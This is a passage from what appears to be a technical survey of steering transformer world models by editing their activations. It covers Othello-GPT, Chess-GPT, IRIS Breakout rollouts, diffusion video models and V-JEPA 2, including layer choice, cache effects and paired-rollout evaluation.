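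Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, also had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that information from earlier layers may survive the edit in the residual stream, or that later layers may compensate for the disturbance, as researchers have seen in language models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, conclude more generally that a network may write and read its representation of the world at many layers, so researchers who can decode it at one layer may not be able to control it there.

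Repeating an addition at every layer makes the additions accumulate, but setting the reading avoids this. In the three-number example, setting the reading to 7 meant adding 3. If the next block then lowers it to 5, setting it again adds only the missing 2, whereas repeating the original addition would take it to 8. The amount the program has to add at each layer also measures how strongly the network restores the old value.

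### "Mine" and "yours"

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) objects to the original Othello result on the grounds that a nonlinear probe might compute the board rather than find it in the model. Nanda and colleagues largely resolved this objection by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%, slightly better than the nonlinear probes.

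The labels matter because the players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. If the model stores ownership along a direction, the direction for "black" reverses with every move, and the two cases cancel in a linear probe trained on all moves. Such a probe still scores about 75%, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains why. A probe given only where the players had placed their discs, ignoring all flips, scored 77% on the black-and-white labels. With ownership labels, that probe scored 81%, while one trained on the model's activations scored 99%. The black-and-white probe had therefore found nothing that required working out the flips.

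With the right labels, vector addition was enough. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer:

| Edit | Error without edit | Gradient edit, nonlinear probe | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A hook for this model has to account for whose turn it is, because the same "mine" vector makes a disc black at one token position and white at the next. Adding the vector at two neighbouring positions therefore produces contradictory boards.

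A successful edit doesn't show that the model relies only on the edited feature to reach its answer. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it can find legal moves without the complete board. But editing the model's representation of the board in late games still cut the error from 1.99 to 0.11. The model seems to use the board even when it has another way to find legal moves.

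### Edits that change other squares

These tests changed one square at a time and scored only the predicted moves. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* shows that even a single-square edit can change another square. In one position, flipping the disc on A1 should not have affected the legal moves, but it also flipped B2 in the model's internal board, and the model then gave a legal move too little probability. The directions for the two squares overlapped, perhaps because the model stores neighbouring squares this way or because the probe used B2 as a clue to A1.

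The three-number example shows the same problem. Suppose the paddle's reading is the second coordinate, which starts at 2. Adding $2\hat{d}$ raises the ball's reading by 2, as intended, but also raises the paddle's reading to 3.6. The edit $(3.33, 0, 0)$ raises the ball's reading by 2 and leaves the paddle's unchanged, but it is two thirds longer than the original edit, so it disturbs the activation more.

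For many features at once, let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the probe's directions, and $y$ the desired readings. Ignoring constant terms, the shortest change that produces them is

$$x' = x + W^{+}(y - Wx)$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$, which exists even when $W$ isn't square. Entries of $y$ that equal the current readings stay where they are. If the directions overlap too much for all the targets to hold exactly, the formula gets as close as possible.

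Baldwin used a more drastic version, $x' = W^{+}y$, which replaces the whole activation with one built from another game's board and discards everything outside the probe's directions. After the fourth layer, the model still clearly, though not perfectly, separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. The probe's directions must therefore contain most of what later layers need.

A successful edit doesn't identify the exact direction, however. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of Othello variants with different rules. The probe directions for standard Othello and for a variant that deletes trapped discs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. Yet directions from standard Othello edited the variant's board almost as well as the variant's own directions did. Chawla and colleagues take this as evidence that the two games share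 a representation. The result may also reflect a lenient test, since they added the vectors at all eight layers, which they warn may over-intervene.

### Chess-GPT

Chess is a harder test, because a player's choice of move depends on much more than the rules. Karvonen (2024) trained 8-layer and 16-layer transformers to predict the next character in records of 16 million human games, in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. Linear probes recovered the contents of over 99% of squares, again with pieces labelled as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

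For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction, for example "my pawn on C2", from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. If the edit works, the model should continue as if the piece were gone. Without the edit, only 41% of the 8-layer model's moves were legal on the board with the piece removed, mostly because it still moved the missing piece. With the edit, 90% of its moves were legal, and the 16-layer model reached 92%. The edit also made the model's other pawns less distinct in the probe's output, which a count of legal moves could easily miss.

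Karvonen also tried setting the probe's output for the piece to a fixed value, using the formula given earlier, but this did 1–2% worse than subtracting with the same strength every time. Choosing the best strength for each position, based on move legality, raised the success rate to about 98%. Many of the remaining failures therefore came from the wrong strength, though a real experiment can't tune each edit on the same test used to score it.

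The same study edited the players' skill. A model that imitates human games can predict better if it estimates how good the players are. Karvonen subtracted the average activation in 2,000 games by weaker players from the average in 2,000 games by stronger ones, and added the difference at every position in the game. The table gives the 16-layer model's win rate against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level:

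| Start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The gain was small from a normal start but large after random moves. A probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill, so the model was probably predicting weak players' moves, and the edit corrected its estimate of skill. The mean difference worked better than a direction taken from a probe in every configuration, with 31.3% against 24.7% in the smaller model's games after random moves. This fits the earlier point that the best direction for reading a feature may not be the best one for changing it.

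### Why the middle layers work best

Karvonen also edited the 8-layer chess model at one layer at a time. These are the percentages of moves that were legal on the edited board, to the nearest whole number:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 8 | 23 | 48 | 73 | 86 | 77 | 57 | 43 |

At the best layer, a single edit came within five points of the multi-layer result, though it needed a larger strength. So one layer can be enough if it is the right one. At the first two layers, the edit did worse than the 41% achieved with no edit at all, so it must have damaged the model's play. (The text calls the best layer "layer 4", apparently counting from zero, which is an easy way to end up editing the wrong layer.)

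In two studies of Othello-GPT, too, the layer with the most accurate probe was not the best one to edit. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time and got the strongest effects in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no effect, even though probes there were 99.5% accurate. Baldwin made about 28,000 whole-board replacements and got the best results at layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6.

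Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) help explain this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted small decision trees that predict each MLP neuron's activation from the board. In the sixth layer, 913 of 2,048 neurons closely followed simple rules, such as firing when a certain diagonal makes a move legal. Such neurons are concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers, while the first five layers mostly build up the model's representation of the board. An edit at the fourth or fifth layer therefore changes this representation when it is nearly complete but before the neurons that detect legal moves have used it. An earlier edit leaves more layers that can restore the old board, and a later one comes after the moves have been chosen.

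To test whether these neurons affect predictions, Singh and colleagues set the ones for one pattern to zero. On squares away from the centre, the probability of a move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons contribute to the prediction, but in most cases the model had another way to make it.

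How the model builds the board is less clear. Maar looked for neurons that follow simple rules for flipping discs, then replaced all other MLP neurons with their average values. The model flipped discs no more accurately than when every neuron was replaced, except in later layers, where fewer neurons were replaced.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that a linear mapping could bring their internal representations into close agreement. This suggests that different architectures represent the board similarly. The study didn't test edits, so it doesn't show that the models use these representations to choose moves.

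### Choosing where to edit the Breakout ball

For Othello and chess, the middle layers are a good place to start because the model has to work out the board from a list of moves. IRIS receives the ball's position more directly, in the tokens of the current frame. Later tokens can copy it from there in the first block, and an edit to $x_5$ at the ball's cell would not change those copies. Edits to the ball's position may therefore need to start earlier or cover several layers. The middle layers are more promising for editing the ball's velocity, which IRIS has to work out from several frames, much as an Othello model works out the board from several moves.

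The sensible approach is to try the edit at every layer and compare each result with the model's prediction when the ball is redrawn in the input frame. The run with the redrawn ball is the clean run in the recovery score, so a score near 1 means the edit had about the same effect as redrawing the ball.

The edit also has to cover the cell the ball leaves, the cell it enters, and perhaps the action position. Earlier frames can also restore the old position, as earlier moves did in Othello. Shifting the ball by the same amount in the last few frames would make them agree with the edit and preserve the ball's apparent velocity.

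The Othello labels also show that a probe's success can depend on the coordinates used for its labels. IRIS may store only the ball's position within a tile, while the token's position indicates where that tile is on the screen. "Left half of the tile" would then mean a different screen position in each column, and a single probe trained on all sixteen tiles could miss a feature that is perfectly linear within each one. Training a separate probe for each tile avoids this. If those probes still predict the ball's position poorly, the ball's distance from the paddle is another coordinate worth trying, because the model needs that distance to predict whether the ball will bounce.

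## Steering a whole rollout

If a hook moves the Breakout ball in one predicted frame and then stops editing, the ball should continue from its new position in later frames, bouncing and breaking different bricks. Whether it does depends on what the model passes from one step to the next.

### Tokens and cached keys and values

Suppose an IRIS rollout starts from six recorded steps, numbered 0 to 5. A hook adds $v$ to $x_5$ at all seventeen positions of step 5. The program then removes the hook, and IRIS generates frame 6 and everything after it. The edit can reach frame 7 in two ways.

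One way the edit can affect later frames is through the sampled tokens. If it changes any of frame 6's sixteen tokens, the model processes the new tokens as ordinary input for frame 7, as it would if the ball had always been there.

The edit can also affect later frames through the key-value cache. Blocks 5 to 9 compute their keys and values for step 5 from the edited stream and store them, and every later position can attend to them. The edit can therefore change frame 7 even when it leaves all sixteen tokens of frame 6 unchanged.

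Recomputing the context without the hook removes the cache route and keeps the tokens:

```python
# tokens: steps 0-5 and the generated frame 6, 118 positions in all
cache = transformer.generate_empty_keys_values(n=1, max_tokens=340)
with torch.no_grad():
    world_model(tokens[:, :118], past_keys_values=cache)   # hook removed
```

Swapping the tokens as well gives four continuations:

| Tokens of frame 6 | Cache for step 5 | What the continuation tests |
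|---|---|---|
| From the edited run | Edited | The ordinary edited rollout |
| From the edited run | Recomputed | Whether the tokens alone carry the edit |
| From the unedited run | Edited | Whether the cache alone carries it |
| From the unedited run | Recomputed | Nothing: it must match the unedited rollout, up to rounding |

An edit to the ball's position should persist through the tokens alone, because the position is visible in the frame. No single frame shows velocity, so an edit to velocity has to persist in the cache until the model has generated at least two frames with the new motion. After that, the tokens show it too. When IRIS flushes its memory during interactive play, an edit can persist only if the retained tokens show it.

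Nobody seems to have run this test on IRIS. The closest evidence is from *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which edited each of three world models once and followed the result for 24 steps. One of them, STORM, is a transformer that samples a discrete code for each frame and keeps a cache. On Cartpole, a simulated pole on a moving cart, the edit improved the overlap between the predicted and real silhouettes by 5.5 percentage points, averaged over steps 9 to 24. Restoring the unedited code at step 1 reduced this gain to 2.4 points, and restoring the unedited cache reduced it to 2.7, so the edit acted partly through the code and partly through the cache. On the other two tasks, the gain over the same steps was under 2 points, too small to divide between the code and the cache with confidence.

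Yao and colleagues' experiment on STORM differs from the IRIS case in two ways. After the transformer had run, they edited the scores from which STORM samples its code, so the edit entered the cache only when the transformer processed the changed code. In IRIS, an edit to $x_5$ enters the cache directly. They also swapped in the cache of the unedited run, which removes every trace of the changed code. Recomputing the IRIS cache from the edited tokens is a gentler test because it removes only what the hook wrote.

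### Embeddings and denoising passes

An embedding model takes its own predicted vector as its next input. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a loop of this kind, in which the sampled latent vector replaces the encoder's features and no real observation enters the rollout. Because the vector isn't rounded to a codebook entry, even a tiny edit carries over to the next step. Whether the edit then grows or fades depends on the model. If the model is a transformer with a cache, the edit can also reach later steps through the cache.

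Editing a diffusion world model also requires choosing which passes to edit, because the model runs the same layers several times per frame. Overworld's model, for example, has separate passes for denoising a frame and for storing it in the cache. A hook that acts only on the denoising passes changes the current picture, which the model then stores in the cache. A hook that acts only on the storing pass leaves the current picture unchanged but alters the cached data available to later frames. Researchers should state which passes they edit, because "one edit at frame 6" could mean either.

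DIAMOND has no cache and predicts each frame from the previous four, so an edit can persist only through the frames it changes. Yao and colleagues edited all three denoising passes of one frame. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the late gain was 5.43 points. It fell to 0.01 when they restored the newest generated frame, but stayed at 5.40 when they restored the three frames before it.

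One vector may not work in every pass. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied video encoders instead of diffusion models partly because diffusion spreads computation over many steps. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) found some encouraging evidence in *SHIFT*, where they steered Flux, a diffusion transformer that generates images from text. A vector computed at the first denoising step worked about as well at all steps as a separate vector for each step. But they added it to the stream that holds the text prompt. The image stream goes from noise to a finished picture, so a ball direction there may well change from pass to pass.

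### Toy example: two competing tokens

This example and the next are invented, with numbers chosen to be easy to follow. Suppose only two tokens are plausible for a grid cell. Token A draws an empty background and token B draws the ball. A's logit is 0.4 higher, and each unit of edit strength closes the gap by 0.1. The probability of A is then

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.4 - 0.1\alpha)}}$$

| Strength $\alpha$ | Gap | Likelier token | Probability of A |
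|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | A | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.2 | A | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 6 | −0.2 | B | 0.45 |

If the program always takes the likelier token, its choice doesn't change until the strength passes 4, and then the ball appears all at once. An experimenter who stopped at 3 would conclude that the direction has no effect. If the program samples instead, the probability of A falls smoothly from 0.60 to 0.50 over the same range, so even a weak edit changes some rollouts.

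It changes few of them, though. At strength 2, the probability moves by 0.05, so edited and unedited runs that use the same random number for this draw differ about 5% of the time. With separate random numbers, two unedited runs would already differ in 48% of cases ($2 \times 0.60 \times 0.40$), and the edit would raise this only to 49%, which makes its effect much harder to detect.

Repeating the edit gives it more chances to change a draw. If the same choice came up at 20 steps with independent draws, an edit of strength 2 would change at least one draw in about 63% of rollouts. Once B has been drawn, the ball is in the input, so the edit may no longer be needed.

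### Toy example: a displacement that fades

Now suppose a single number $x$ measures how far a feature is from its unedited value, and follows

$$x(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t) + u(t)$$

where $u(t)$ is the edit at step $t$. The model keeps 80% of any displacement from one step to the next. The table shows three ways of editing, counting from the moment when $x$ first reaches 1:

| Steps later | One push of 1 | Three pushes of 1 | A push of 1 at every step |
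|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| Long run | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

If a displacement in $x$ shrinks by 20% at each step, a single displacement of 1 falls to 0.33 after five steps. Adding 1 at every step instead moves the displacement toward 5, where the 20% lost equals the 1 added. Tuning the strength on a single frame and then leaving the hook on would therefore eventually produce five times the intended change. Holding $x$ at 1 takes one push of 1, followed by 0.2 per step.

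The outcome in this example depends on the factor of 0.8, and real features have different factors. A Breakout ball in free flight should have a factor of about 1, because a ball moved five pixels to the right stays five pixels to the right of its old path until it hits something. One push is then enough to keep it displaced, while a constant push would move it further each step, like an added sideways velocity. A bounce can briefly make the factor much larger than 1, because a small displacement can decide whether the paddle hits the ball.

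Yao and colleagues give the general version, in which the change at step $h$ after a small edit is roughly the original change multiplied by the model's Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that link each step's state to the next. If every Jacobian scales a vector's length by at most $\lambda < 1$, the effect fades at least as fast as $\lambda^h$. Otherwise it can persist, grow or reverse. This analysis holds only where the transition is smooth, so it doesn't cover the jump when a sampled token changes.

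A matrix can also turn a vector, which a single number can't describe. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed an edit through the recurrent model of two colliding discs in which Liu and Chen had found directions for changing velocity. The original edit lay within four directions of the 192-dimensional state. One step later, those four directions contained only 0.8–13.7% of the difference between the edited and unedited states, measured by squared length. When Chen and Liu carried the four directions forward using the Jacobians, the resulting directions contained 86.9–97.4% of the difference after one step and 87.8–98.3% after twelve. The edit's effect therefore still lay mostly within four directions, but those directions had changed. A measurement at step 6 along the direction added at step 5 could be near zero even though the edit was still affecting the state. For the same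 reason, adding the original vector again doesn't necessarily strengthen what remains of the edit.

### One edit, a window or a constant push

Editing the activations only once best tests whether the model itself carries the change forward, because no later edits reinforce it. A single edit suits features that persist in the environment, such as the ball's position or velocity.

A short window is better when many older frames contradict the edit. In IRIS, up to nineteen can. A window also helps when a token needs several draws to flip. The program should stop editing once the decoded ball has moved, and only later frames count as evidence that the change persists.

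Applying the same intervention at every step suits conditions that should hold throughout the rollout, such as a property of the fluid in a flow simulation. It can maintain a feature that the model would otherwise lose immediately, so success shows that the intervention can control the rollout, but not that the model would retain the feature without it. In Breakout, it could also keep pushing the ball after the ball had reached the right place. Adjusting the strength during the rollout avoids this but requires measuring the feature at every step.

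The best-known case of steering a physics simulator calls for a sustained intervention. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) steered Walrus, a large transformer trained to predict fluid flows and other physical systems. They recorded its activations on simulations from two contrasting regimes, such as with and without vortices, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. Adding this direction while the model ran could introduce the feature into a simulation or remove it, including in physical systems other than the original one. This transfer makes it less likely that the direction encodes only the look of one dataset, but it doesn't show whether the altered flows obey the equations of motion. Testing that would require comparing them with a numerical solver's output.

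### Two rollouts that differ only in the edit

Every claim about an edited rollout is a comparison with the rollout that would have happened without the edit. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) describes how to produce two runs that share everything up to the intervention and all the random numbers after it. Because the model generated the original run, the program can store those numbers instead of inferring them from a video. In a diffusion model, they are the initial noise of each frame and any noise added during denoising. In a token model, they are the random numbers used to sample each token.

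Setting the same seed isn't always enough. If the policy draws its actions from the same generator, or one run ends an episode early, the two runs go out of step and every later draw differs. Ma and colleagues therefore tie each random number to a time step. For IRIS, this could look as follows:

```python
u = torch.rand(steps, 16, 512)
noise = -torch.log(-torch.log(u))          # Gumbel noise, stored once

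def sample(logits, step, cell):
    return (logits + noise[step, cell]).argmax(-1)
```

Adding Gumbel noise to the logits and taking the largest gives an exact sample from the model's probabilities. Ma and colleagues treat this as equivalent to the more common method, which lays the 512 token probabilities end to end and picks the token where a uniform random number lands. Gumbel noise is better for pairing an edited rollout with an unedited one. If an edit raises only one token's logit and the noise is reused, the Gumbel draw either stays the same or switches to that token. With the other method, the edit also moves the boundaries between other tokens, so the draw can switch between two tokens whose logits didn't change. Any random draws for rewards and episode ends need stored noise too.

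A protocol for the ball could then run like this:

1. Choose a few dozen recorded starting points from different episodes, and for each one a fixed action sequence and several sets of noise.
2. Run the model twice without an edit. The two rollouts must be identical.
3. Run it with the edit, using the same start, actions and noise. Also run it with a random vector of equal length.
4. Average the results within each episode before averaging across episodes, because rollouts from the same episode aren't independent.
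5. Repeat the experiment with the policy choosing the actions, always taking its most probable one.

The first rollouts use fixed actions because a policy can hide an edit's effect. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) uses a deterministic policy in Pong, so identical observations lead to identical actions. Most of its short disturbances had no lasting effect because the policy compensated for them. In one full game, two of 15 blackouts counted as causal. In Breakout, a good policy could likewise move the paddle to meet the displaced ball, so that the edit doesn't change the score.

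### Three curves

The effect of the edit should be plotted at every step, because an average can hide a ball that moves for two frames and then jumps back. The obvious curve is the target, here the horizontal distance between the ball in the edited and unedited rollouts:

$$\Delta(h) = \text{ball}_{\text{edited}}(h) - \text{ball}_{\text{unedited}}(h)$$

The correct value of $\Delta(h)$ isn't constant, because a moved ball hits a wall or brick at a different time. Running the real game with and without the move gives the correct value. *Do-JEPA* (2026) saves a simulator's complete state, including its random-number state, then runs the simulator forward from it twice, changing a single action in one of the runs. Replaying either run reproduces it exactly. For Breakout, one would instead change the ball's position in the console's memory.

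The next curve covers everything that should have stayed the same. Ma and colleagues compare the two real branches to find the region $D_h$ that the intervention has affected by step $h$, then measure how much the model's two rollouts differ outside it:

$$L(h) = d\big(x^{\text{edited}}_h (1 - D_h),\; x^{\text{unedited}}_h (1 - D_h)\big)$$

Here $x_h$ is a frame, $D_h$ is 1 inside the affected region and 0 elsewhere, and $d$ is a distance between images. Just after the edit, the region contains only the ball's old and new positions. Later it also includes any brick that breaks in only one of the two games. With shared noise, the edit must have caused any flicker in a paddle outside the region, which could otherwise be chance. If the camera moves, the region soon covers the whole frame and the measure becomes useless, but Breakout's view is fixed. So far Ma and colleagues have shown the method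 only in a small grid world.

The last curve measures realism. In *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models*, Ramanana Rahary, Bai and colleagues (2026) score rollouts with FID and FVD, which compare the statistics of many generated images or clips with those of real ones. They used 2,048 clips per environment and scored the last 16 of 96 generated frames. They warn that PSNR, a common pixel-by-pixel score, rewards blurry pictures. Breakout also allows checks that need less computation. One is to count the balls, since a failed edit often leaves two or none. Another is to run the unedited model over the edited rollout and record the probability it assigns to each token. The probability should drop when the ball jumps and recover afterwards. If it stays low, the rollout no longer resembles the games the model was trained on.

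### Drift in unedited rollouts

World models make errors even without an intervention. In *On Memory* (Laird and Clark, 2025), a transformer with a nine-frame context generated a twenty-step rollout in a maze, and in the second half it began to add objects and walls that weren't there. It would be a mistake to attribute such errors to an edit, or to credit an edit with a ball position that is within the model's usual error.

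In an example from Yao and colleagues, an edit raised STORM's accuracy in drawing the terrain of CoinRun, a platform game, from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so nearly 9 points of benefit remained. Comparing the 70.0% with the original 72.2% would have hidden that benefit. Of the 26 points the edited rollout lost, about 11 were ordinary drift and 15 were the edit wearing off.

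The Breakout baseline should include how far the unedited rollout strays from the real recording under the same actions, and how far unedited rollouts with different noise stray from each other. Once these distances exceed the intended displacement, you can learn little from comparing the edited ball with the real game, but the paired difference can still show that the edit is having an effect.

More memory can reduce drift. Laird and Clark cut the mean squared image error over ten steps from 0.038 to 0.011 by placing cached earlier frames in the context. But this might make a single edit harder to sustain, because more frames in the context would show the ball in its old place.

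Some models rarely or never show the ball in Breakout, even in unedited rollouts. Yao and colleagues had planned to use the game but dropped it after checking those rollouts. Over eight steps, their detector found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's frames, 5.1% of STORM's and none of the 1,992 from DreamerV3, a recurrent world model. The STORM model came from an interrupted training run. Yao and colleagues didn't test IRIS, so the first step with that model is to check how often the ball appears in its unedited rollouts.

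### Edited rollouts so far

Few studies have followed an edit through a game or video rollout. Zhang measured only the next-token predictions of IRIS. Yao and colleagues write that no earlier method measured what remains after a single internal correction stops. This claim seems slightly too strong, since Liu and Chen had already made one edit to their two-disc model and then run it for twelve steps. For models that generate pictures, though, *RolloutFaith* is the most thorough study available.

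It covers three models and three tasks. Each model makes four predictions without an edit, receives one edit, and then continues alone. As a reference, Yao and colleagues replaced the activation with one that the same model computed from real frames. This shows how much an edit at that place could achieve if someone already knew the right answer. They also tried ten methods that have to work out the edit for themselves, including probe directions and differences of means. These are the gains for DIAMOND, in percentage points over the unedited rollout:

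| Task | Reference, edited frame | Reference, average of next 8 | Reference, step 8 | Best of the ten methods, average of next 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 15.2 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Cartpole | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| CoinRun | 7.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The benefit fades in Crafter and CoinRun but doubles in Cartpole, so there is no single rate of decay even within one model. If the Crafter gain fell by the same factor at each step, that factor would be about 0.92, which is a slower decay than in the toy example. The reference edit still helped over the next eight steps in all nine combinations of model and task. It beat the ten methods in eight of the nine combinations, usually by a wide margin.

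Learned edits may still be able to last, despite the low scores in the last column. Yao and colleagues picked each of the ten methods' settings by its eight-step gain on validation data, but they fitted the edits only to the edited step, with at most 36 training events per task. They also trained one method, LoReFT, which learns an edit confined to a few directions, on the four frames after the edit instead of the edited frame. For DIAMOND on Cartpole, this raised the average gain over eight steps from 0.3 to 3.2 points, although the edited frame barely improved. On CoinRun, the same change made the edited frame 8.7 points worse than no edit. Across all nine combinations, training on later frames gave better results for the edited frame in three, for the eight-step average in five, and for steps 17 to 24 in six. This pattern suggests that training on later frames helps edits last, but several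 of the differences are tiny.

All these edits repair mistakes by moving a prediction towards what really happened. Moving the Breakout ball instead pushes the prediction towards something that contradicts the earlier frames. I expect that to be harder to sustain, though *RolloutFaith* doesn't test it.

### Changing the action or the frame instead

A program can get a different future by changing the action, or by redrawing the input frame and letting the model process it normally. Either can be easier than editing activations.

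Changing the action requires no hook, direction or choice of layer. In Breakout, however, actions move only the paddle, so they can redirect the ball at the next bounce but can't shift it in mid-air. The model may also predict the consequences of an action incorrectly. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) gave the same changed actions to a simulated running robot and to three versions of a world model, then compared the effects on the robot's speed five steps later. The model's predicted effects were worse than predicting no effect, with $R^2$ between −6.3 and −3.4, even though a probe could read the current speed from its state. Another type of model did better, with $R^2$ close to zero. Changed actions can also take effect late. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues point out that a model that compresses eight video frames into one latent frame needs all eight actions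 first, which causes a delay of 400 ms at 20 frames per second.

Redrawing the frames is the natural alternative to editing activations for moving the ball. The program erases the ball from the last few frames and paints it elsewhere along a consistent path, and IRIS encodes the result. All the activations then come from an ordinary-looking input, and the cache matches the tokens. A program can also move the ball in the middle of a rollout by directly replacing the tokens of a generated frame.

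Liu and Chen compared the two approaches in their disc model, and editing the observation worked at least as well as editing the hidden state. When they changed both velocity components of a disc through an edited observation, 97.0% of the rollouts met all their criteria, compared with 90.1% for a single edit to the hidden state. In models trained on a wider range of such changes, the figures were 99.0% and 98.0%.

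Redrawing the frame is therefore the sensible choice for someone who only wants to see Breakout continue with the ball further right. A hook is worth the extra work to study how the model represents the ball, or to change a feature that no input controls. Even then, the redrawn rollout is the right baseline, because if IRIS can't continue the game properly from a redrawn ball, a failed activation edit is only weak evidence that the direction or the layer was wrong.

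## Why some features can be steered and others cannot

Suppose IRIS continues the game correctly after the ball is redrawn, but an edit to its activations leaves the ball where it was or also moves the paddle. If the hook has passed its acceptance tests, the cause is probably how the model stores the ball's position. Nobody has confirmed the cause in IRIS, but several studies of other models describe similar failures and suggest different causes.

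### Motion direction in V-JEPA 2

Joseph and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of video encoders that don't generate frames. The relevant clips show a single ball rolling across the floor at one of eight angles. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its angle only from about a third of the way through the network. That is around layer 8 in V-JEPA 2-L, which has 24 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers.

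To find out how widely the model spreads the angle $\theta$, they trained a probe, removed what it had found, and tried again:

1. Train a linear probe to predict $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$. (Using two outputs avoids the jump from 359° to 0°.)
2. Remove the probe's two weight directions from every activation: $X \leftarrow X - XQQ^\top$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those two directions.
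3. Train a new probe on what is left.
4. Repeat until the probe does little better than guessing, with an $R^2$ below 0.1 or an average error above 80°. Guessing gives about 90°.

If one pair of directions held all the information, the second probe would fail. Instead, Joseph and colleagues estimate that the angle takes up roughly 40 to 50 directions, and up to 80 near the output. The count depends on the run. For layer 8, they report 50 directions in one experiment and 136 in another.

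They then steered the angle by changing the activation's components along the removed directions until every probe's output matched the target angle, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Using all the directions at layer 8 reduced the error to below 0.5°, while using a single probe left it above 80°. Eight evenly spaced angles are on average 90° away from any one of them, so the single-probe edit had almost no effect.

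### What the half-degree error measures

The experiment didn't test whether steering changed V-JEPA 2's prediction of the ball's direction, although these figures suggest it did. According to the appendix, Joseph and colleagues trained the steering probes on 240 clips and a separate evaluation probe on another 103. They edited the layer-8 activations of those 103 clips and applied the evaluation probe directly to the edited activations. The test therefore didn't depend on layers 9 to 23 or on the part of V-JEPA 2 that makes predictions.

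The appendix also reports a weaker effect, in which the error relative to the target fell from 82.9° to 11.9° with 20 probes and stayed above 50° with one to five. The appendix does not include an error below 0.5°. That figure may come from the steering probes themselves, which the edit forces to output the target.

There is also a reason to doubt that moving the evaluation probe takes dozens of directions. Let $c = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$ be the covariance between the activation $x$ and some quantity $y$, which is the direction that a difference of means estimates. Adding $\Delta c / \mathrm{Var}(y)$ to the activation changes the reading of any linear probe $w$ by

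$$w \cdot \frac{\Delta\, c}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \Delta\, \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w \cdot x,\; y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

If the probe is accurate, $w \cdot x$ is nearly equal to $y$ apart from a constant, so the fraction is close to 1 and the reading changes by about $\Delta$. The same change shifts the reading of every accurate linear probe by about this amount. An angle needs one such vector for its sine and one for its cosine, so two directions should be enough.

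Removing probe weights takes more rounds than that because the weights generally don't point along $c$. In the earlier example, one coordinate held ball position plus score and another held the score alone, so the best probe for the ball was $(1, -1)$. After removing that direction, the remaining activation still rises with the ball's position, and a second probe can recover the position from it. Removing $(1, 0)$ instead leaves only the score. With 240 clips and 1,024 dimensions, many weight vectors also fit the training clips equally well, so a steering probe and an evaluation probe can both be accurate but point in quite different directions.

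Joseph and colleagues tried something similar. Many MLP neurons each respond most strongly to a particular angle, and together these neurons form a ring. Changing only the ring did not steer the angle effectively. But an MLP's output is only one of many contributions to the residual stream, and they give no figures for this attempt. A two-vector edit to the residual stream, with the effect measured at the output, would be a better test.

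### One vector per token

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in generated video. They used three diffusion transformers (Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0) and chose random seeds for which the ball rolled left. They then regenerated these videos while pushing the activations towards "right" during the early, noisy passes.

The push reversed the ball's direction more often than a prompt asking for a ball that rolls right did. The prompt worked for 30% of the seeds in Wan, 4% in Open-Sora and 1.7% in CogVideoX. A control push towards "left" never made the ball roll right. Choosing between left and right is easier than setting an exact angle, but the result shows that steering motion doesn't always take dozens of separate activation directions.

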